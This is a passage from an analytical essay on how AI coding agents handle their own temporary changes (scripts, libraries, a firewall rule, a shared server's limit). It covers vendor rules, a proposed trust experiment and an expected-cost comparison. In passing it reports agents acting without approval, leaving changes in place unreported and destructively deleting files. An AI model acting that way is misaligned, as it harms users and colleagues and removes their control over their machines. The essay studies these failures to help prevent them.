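Users may lose trust in an agent even if it reports promptly and accurately. The scheduling agent that acted without approval on Day 4 told the user at once, and trust still fell. A report can correct what the user believes about their machine, but the agent will still have acted without permission.

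### An experiment that would compare the options

No experiment was found that compares reverting, asking and reporting directly. Pochampally and colleagues call for more research on how reversibility and visibility to others affect trust, but the three options need a test of their own. It could randomly assign developers to five groups, whose agents would handle temporary changes in different ways:

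- The agent reverts them and says nothing.
- The agent reverts them and lists what it reverted.
- The agent asks before it reverts anything.
- The agent leaves them in place and lists them.
- The agent leaves them in place and says nothing.

Each developer would complete ten debugging tasks over two weeks. The researchers would replay recorded work, as Yang, Pu and colleagues did, so that every group received the same fixes. In one task, the developer would have a reason to keep an upgraded library, so an agent that always reverts would make a mistake. In another, the agent would have switched off a firewall rule that the developer needed, so an agent that leaves everything in place would make a mistake.

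After these two tasks, the researchers would show the true state of the machine to a randomly chosen half of each group. They couldn't wait to see who found the mistakes, because those developers would probably be more careful than the rest and might have trusted the agent less from the start.

The experiment would need to measure trust and reliance separately. Developers would rate their trust before and after each task, and the software would record whether they checked any settings. Developers would also estimate the chance that every temporary change had been reverted. If a group's average estimate was 90% but only 60% of its machines had no temporary changes left, the group would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

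By a common rule of thumb, each group needs 16/*δ*² people, where *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take 64 people per group, or 320 in total. Comparing only the developers who had seen the true state of their machines would require twice as many.

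## Choosing an option for each change

Whether an agent should revert a change, ask first or report it depends on the change. Companies that build agents have published rules that settle some cases. For the rest, the agent can estimate how much trouble each option is likely to cause the user.

### What OpenAI expects of an agent

OpenAI added two principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent must act within an agreed "scope of autonomy", and it must control its side effects and tell the user about them.

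In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI defines the scope as the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and the points at which the agent must stop for approval. A coding tool's design can set the scope, or the agent can propose one, such as a plan and a budget before it books a business trip. The agent may not go beyond the scope, even to serve the user's interest. A request to fix a failing test plausibly covers experiments on the developer's own computer, but much less clearly covers experiments on a server that colleagues use.

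Within the scope, the agent should prefer steps it can easily reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse. So switching the firewall rule back on is better than leaving it off and putting an undo command in the report. The agent should also avoid disrupting people other than the user. Before an irreversible step, it should prepare for a failure or a sudden shutdown, for instance by backing up the current state. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the agent suggests archiving them instead so the user can get them back.

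OpenAI wants the agent to skip trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want. If the agent is still unsure, its assumptions should be acceptable in every plausible case. The firewall rule easily passes this test, because turning it back on does little harm whatever the developer prefers. The server's time limit is harder to decide, because going back to 30 seconds may cut off a colleague's job, while staying at 120 may use up the server's connections.

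OpenAI published a revised edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that it moves the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to the "user" level, which they can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may make little difference in practice, since users could already agree to a wider scope. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the guidance on authorisation and trade-offs is now clearer, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, agreed limits still hold even when exceeding them would help the user.

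According to a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So an agent that is 98% sure the developer would approve of a change still doesn't have the developer's approval. For the agent's own temporary changes, this favours reverting, because the baseline is usually the last state that the user chose or accepted.

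### Rules for coding agents

OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) prints the full instructions for the coding agent Codex as of September 2025. In the mode where Codex may never ask for approval, it may write tests and scripts to check its work but must remove them before it finishes. Codex must never revert changes it didn't make unless the user explicitly asks it to. If it notices unexpected changes while working, it must stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed.

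OpenAI has since added a ban on amending commits without a request, in a code change titled *feat: clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend commits unless requested*. The rule against reverting other people's changes also appears in a later copy of the prompt, which Tech Dev Notes published from version 0.148 alpha of the Codex command-line tool.

The September 2025 instructions require the agent to remove its own tests and scripts, but they don't mention restoring a setting, a package or a running program. The guidance on the final message covers changes to code but not to the machine. Two of the rules can also conflict when Codex is running unattended, because it has to stop and ask if it finds an unexpected change, but nobody is there to answer. Leaving that change alone, continuing with other work and asking about it in the final message would serve the purpose of both rules.

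Anthropic's sample instructions for developers contain a similar conflict. The line about removing temporary files conflicts with a longer instruction for Claude Opus 4.6, which requires confirmation for actions such as deleting files. A developer who copies both gives the agent contradictory rules about its scratch scripts. Adding one sentence would resolve the contradiction: "You may delete files you created during this task, but ask before you delete any others." The longer instruction also prohibits discarding unfamiliar files, which may be unfinished work, and bypassing safety checks to get past an obstacle.

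Applied to the database example, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Change | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Codex instructions (September 2025) | Anthropic's sample instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Scratch scripts | Delete them in a way the agent can reverse | Remove them before finishing, at least in the mode without approvals | Remove them, or ask first, depending on the instruction |
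| (b) Library | Clarify, or choose what is acceptable either way | May need approval to install; no rule for cleanup | Act freely, since the change is local and reversible |
| (c) Firewall rule | Prefer a step that the agent reverses itself | No specific rule | Probably act freely, for the same reason |
| (d) Server's limit | Stay within scope and avoid disrupting others | No specific rule | Ask before changing it |

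The rules are clearest about other people's work and shared systems. They give little help with the library, where the agent has to work out what the developer wants.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

Developers could fill these gaps with more rules, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both been shortening their instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, for its more advanced models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

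Anthropic had written many of the old rules to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models, such as deleting files, but some were wrong in particular situations. For example, the old rule for code comments was to write none by default and never more than one short line. The new rule is to match the surrounding code. Anthropic also found requests in its employees' sessions where the system prompt, the project's instructions and the user's instructions conflicted over comments or documentation, so the model first had to work out which to follow.

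OpenAI reported that shorter prompts raised scores in its internal coding evaluations by 10–15% and cut the amount of text the model processed by 41–66% (*Outcome-First Prompting*, 2026).

Strict rules for cleanup would have the same problem. An agent told to "always restore the baseline" would bring back the old library even if the fix needs the new one, and an agent told to "never delete a file without asking" would ask about every scratch script.

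However, the coding evaluations are weak evidence that an agent doesn't need cleanup rules, since they may check little more than whether the code works. Rare accidents are also hard to detect. Suppose a shorter prompt caused one destructive cleanup in every 5,000 tasks. An evaluation with 500 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of including one, while users who ran a million tasks would experience about 200.

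Rules also make an agent more predictable, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for including default rules in the Model Spec. A developer who knows that the agent never touches other people's edits can leave unfinished work in the project. A harness can enforce a rule if it can check the rule's conditions. Even without enforcement, one sentence can sometimes change what an agent does. Codex CLI, for example, stopped rewriting working code to fit outdated instructions after researchers added a sentence telling agents to follow the code.

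Both companies have kept some firm rules. The September 2025 Codex instructions are about 40% as long as those for GPT-5, but they still ban reverting other people's changes. Anthropic advises developers not to overconstrain the guides they write for the model, "except in highly important areas".

An agent with rules to follow and good judgement can still make mistakes while cleaning up. The developer who lost 48,218 files had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and the agent had tried to protect them.

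Rules seem best suited to facts that a program can check, such as whether the agent made a change and whether anybody has altered the item since. The agent has to judge what the user wants, because no program can look that up. Including the reason for a rule helps the model apply it to new cases. In Anthropic's example, an instruction never to use ellipses works better with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud. A rule for temporary changes could be "Switch any protection back on as soon as you have your result, because people may not notice it is off." The agent could apply this to a private folder it had opened to every user as well as to the firewall.

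New instructions can have unintended effects, so developers should test them. When a user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* advises letting it make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* warns that requests for status updates during the work can make the model stop abruptly. This could leave every temporary change in place, so it is safer to ask these models for the list of changes only at the end.

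### Comparing expected costs

Where the rules leave a choice, the agent can compare the expected cost of each option, which is the average cost if the same situation came up many times. Four quantities are specific to a change or to the people involved:

- *p* is the chance that the user wants to keep the change.
- *W* is the cost of wrongly undoing it.
- *L* is the cost of a leftover change that nobody notices.
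- *f* is the cost of correcting the item once the user has noticed the problem.

The other four describe the exchange with the user. The burden of a question is *a*, and the user answers it wrongly with probability *e*. The burden of reading one line of the report is *r*, and the user notices that line with probability *q*.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Revert silently | *pW* |
| Ask | *a* + *e*[*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*] |
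| Leave and report | *r* + (1 − *p*)[*qf* + (1 − *q*)*L*] |
| Revert and report | *r* + *p*[*qf* + (1 − *q*)*W*] |

A silent revert does harm only if the user wanted the change, so its expected harm is *pW*. If the agent asks, the user always has to deal with the question, and a wrong answer makes the agent undo a wanted change or keep an unwanted one. If the agent leaves the change and reports it, the change is unwanted with probability 1 − *p*. In that case, if the user notices the line in the report, the harm is *f*, the effort of correcting the item. If they miss it, the harm is *L*. Reverting and reporting works the same way, except that the mistake is undoing a wanted change.

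#### Costs for the four changes

All the numbers below are assumptions, with people's time given in minutes. A question takes 1 minute (*a* = 1), and one answer in ten is wrong (*e* = 0.1). A report line takes 6 seconds to read (*r* = 0.1), the developer notices it 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6), and correcting an item takes 30 seconds (*f* = 0.5).

| Change | *p* | *W* | *L* | Reason for the assumed costs |
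|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Scratch scripts | 0.02 | 10 | 5 | Writing a script again; clutter |
| (b) Library | 0.6 | 60 | 20 | Finding out why the fix broke; explaining a difference between two computers |
| (c) Firewall rule | 0.1 | 30 | 1,000 | Finding out why a connection fails; a small chance of an intrusion |
| (d) Server's limit | 0.5 | 200 | 200 | Repeating a colleague's job; looking for the cause of a shortage of connections |

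For the library, leaving and reporting costs 0.1 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 20), which is 3.42 minutes. The other results follow in the same way, with the cheapest option for each change in bold:

| Change | Revert silently | Ask | Leave and report | Revert and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Scratch scripts | 0.20 | 1.51 | 2.35 | **0.19** |
| (b) Library | 36.00 | 5.40 | **3.42** | 14.68 |
| (c) Firewall rule | 3.00 | 91.30 | 360.37 | **1.33** |
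| (d) Server's limit | 100.00 | **21.00** | 40.25 | 40.25 |

No single option is best for all four changes. If the agent picks the option that wastes the least time for each change, the developer and their colleagues lose about 26 minutes in total. If it has to treat every change the same way, its best choice is to revert and report, which loses them about 56 minutes. They lose about 119 minutes if it asks about everything and about 139 if it reverts everything silently. If it leaves everything in place and reports it, they lose about 406, mostly because of the firewall rule. The agent in the original example left all four changes in place without telling anyone, for an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L* per change, or about 1,013 minutes in total.

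#### How sure the agent needs to be

The formulas also show how confident the agent must be that the user wants a change before it should keep it. If a noticed mistake costs almost nothing to correct, reverting is cheaper than leaving the change whenever *pW* < (1 − *p*)*L*. This is the same as

*p* < *L* / (*L* + *W*).

The threshold is about 33% for the scripts, 25% for the library, 97% for the firewall rule and 50% for the server's limit. The agent should switch the firewall rule back on unless it is almost certain that the developer wants it off. Even a moderate chance that the developer wants the new library version is a reason to keep it.

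Asking is most useful near the threshold. With the other values unchanged, asking about the library is the best option when *p* is between about 14% and 44%. The agent should revert the upgrade below that range and leave the new version in place above it, and in both cases report what it did.

The agent can also change the estimates by finding out more. Suppose it reinstalls the old version and the fix still passes the test. Going back to the old version is then less likely to cause trouble, and *W* might fall from 60 minutes to 10. The estimates would then be 2.4 minutes for asking, 2.7 for reverting and reporting, and 3.4 for leaving and reporting, which are close enough that a wrong choice would make little difference.

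### How the answers depend on attention

The values of *q* and *e* are the least certain. No study has measured how often people notice a line about a leftover change, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest that careless answers may be much more common than one in ten. The table gives the value at which the cheapest option changes if everything else stays the same:

| Change | Cheapest option | What would change it |
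|---|---|---|
| (a) Scratch scripts | Revert and report | Revert silently if *q* is below 0.53 |
| (b) Library | Leave and report | Ask if *e* is below 0.055 or *q* is below 0.35 |
| (c) Firewall rule | Revert and report | Revert silently if *q* is below 0.03; ask if *e* is below 0.0004 |
| (d) Server's limit | Ask | Report if *e* is above 0.20 or *q* is above 0.79 |

Asking about the firewall rule would become the better option only if the developer answered wrongly less than once in 2,700 times. An agent should never ask about the scripts, however careful the developer is, because the question alone loses 1 minute and a silent revert loses 0.2 minutes.

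The choice for the library is much less stable, because a well-worded question could easily bring *e* below 5.5%. If *e* is 2%, asking loses 1.9 minutes, while leaving the new version and reporting it still loses 3.4. An agent can therefore reasonably ask about the library if its developer is attentive, but should leave the new version and report it if the developer approves everything.

For the server, asking works well only if the developer thinks before answering. If the developer answers wrongly 40% of the time, asking loses an average of 81 minutes, about twice as much as reporting. Reporting loses the same amount on average whether the agent restores the setting to 30 seconds or leaves it at 120, because we assumed that both mistakes are equally likely and lose equal time. To choose between the two settings, the agent would need to know more, such as whether a colleague's job is running.

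### What the comparison leaves out

The formulas treat each change separately, but each question or report item leaves the developer less attention for the others. If a needless question about the scripts made the developer one percentage point more likely to answer the server question wrongly, it would add 2 minutes to the expected time lost, twice as much as the question itself takes.

Reports have the same problem. Telling the developer about the deleted scripts saves only 0.014 minutes, or less than a second, compared with deleting them silently. If the extra line lowered the chance that the developer notices the library from 60% to 59%, it would lose over five times as much time as it saved. The agent can avoid most of this loss by mentioning the scripts and the firewall rule in one short sentence after listing the changes that are still in place.

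**Careless answers.** The formula for asking assumes that a careless answer is wrong whichever setting the developer wants. But many careless answers are a reflexive "yes". If the agent asks "Shall I switch the firewall rule back on?", a "yes" restores the safer value and does harm only if the developer wanted the rule off. If one answer in ten is careless, the expected loss from asking would then be 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 minutes instead of 91.3.

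The value *a* includes the developer's time but not the time the change stays in place while the agent waits for an answer. If the 1,000 minutes for the firewall rule are spread evenly over three months, each day of waiting adds about 11 minutes.

**Accidents during the revert.** The formulas hold only if the agent reverts exactly what it intends to. Suppose one cleanup in 10,000 deletes files worth 10,000 minutes of work. This adds 1 minute to the expected loss from deleting the scripts, five times the loss from guessing the developer's wishes wrongly. Deleting the scripts would still lose less time than leaving them, but checking the paths would help more than thinking harder about whether the developer wants to keep the scripts.

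**Changes that nobody can undo.** The small value of *f* assumes that the developer can easily correct the agent's mistake. If the agent has permanently erased a script, the developer can't restore it even after noticing the line in the report, so *f* equals *W*. Reverting and reporting then takes 0.3 minutes, more than a silent revert. The developer may still want to know what happened, but the report saves time only if the agent moved the script to the trash or kept a copy.

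The formulas add up everybody's minutes, but the developer can't agree to a loss on a colleague's behalf. A colleague whose job fails may also object much more strongly than they would to losing 200 minutes. The comparison begins after the agent has changed the server's limit, so it omits asking before the change, which is probably the best option.

**Rare disasters and trust.** An average loss of 1,000 minutes could mean a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100,000 minutes, or about 1,700 hours. Many people would give up more than 1,000 minutes to avoid that risk. The comparison also ignores the trust a user may lose in the agent after discovering a silent revert. For the scripts, where the two options differ by less than a second, that possible loss of trust is reason enough to mention the deletion.

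The agent's estimate of *p* may also be wrong. An agent that made a change because it seemed sensible may be inclined to think the user wants to keep it. Precise values for the other numbers in the calculation don't correct an unreliable estimate of *p*. The calculation is most useful when one option is far better than the others, as with the firewall rule, or when it shows which fact the agent should check next.

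### A decision procedure

An agent doesn't need to put numbers on every change. It can go through the change log after the requested result works and take these steps for each entry:

1. **Check ownership.** Confirm that the agent made the change and that the item still has the value the agent gave it. If somebody has changed it since, leave it alone and ask, unless it is already back at its baseline. If other people use the item, as with the server's limit, ask before making the change in the first place. If it is too late for that, ask before reverting.
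2. **Check reversibility.** Make sure that the agent or the user can undo the revert. Move files to the trash, and save any value before replacing it. If there is no way back, ask.
3. **Judge what the user wants.** Look for evidence in the request and the project, and test whether the requested result works without the change. Then choose between keeping and reverting by comparing the two possible mistakes. The worse an unnoticed leftover would be, the surer the agent must be before it keeps the change.
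4. **Weigh the stakes.** If a wrong choice would cost less than a question, don't ask. If it would cost much more and the agent is still unsure, ask, unless the user is likely to answer without reading. Restore any protection, such as the firewall rule, before waiting for the answer.
5. **Report the outcome.** List the changes still in place first, with their old values and a way to undo them. Then mention what the agent reverted.

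In an unattended run, nobody can answer the questions in steps 1, 2 and 4, so the agent should follow the user's advance instructions, leave alone anything it can't restore, and list each unanswered question at the top of its report.
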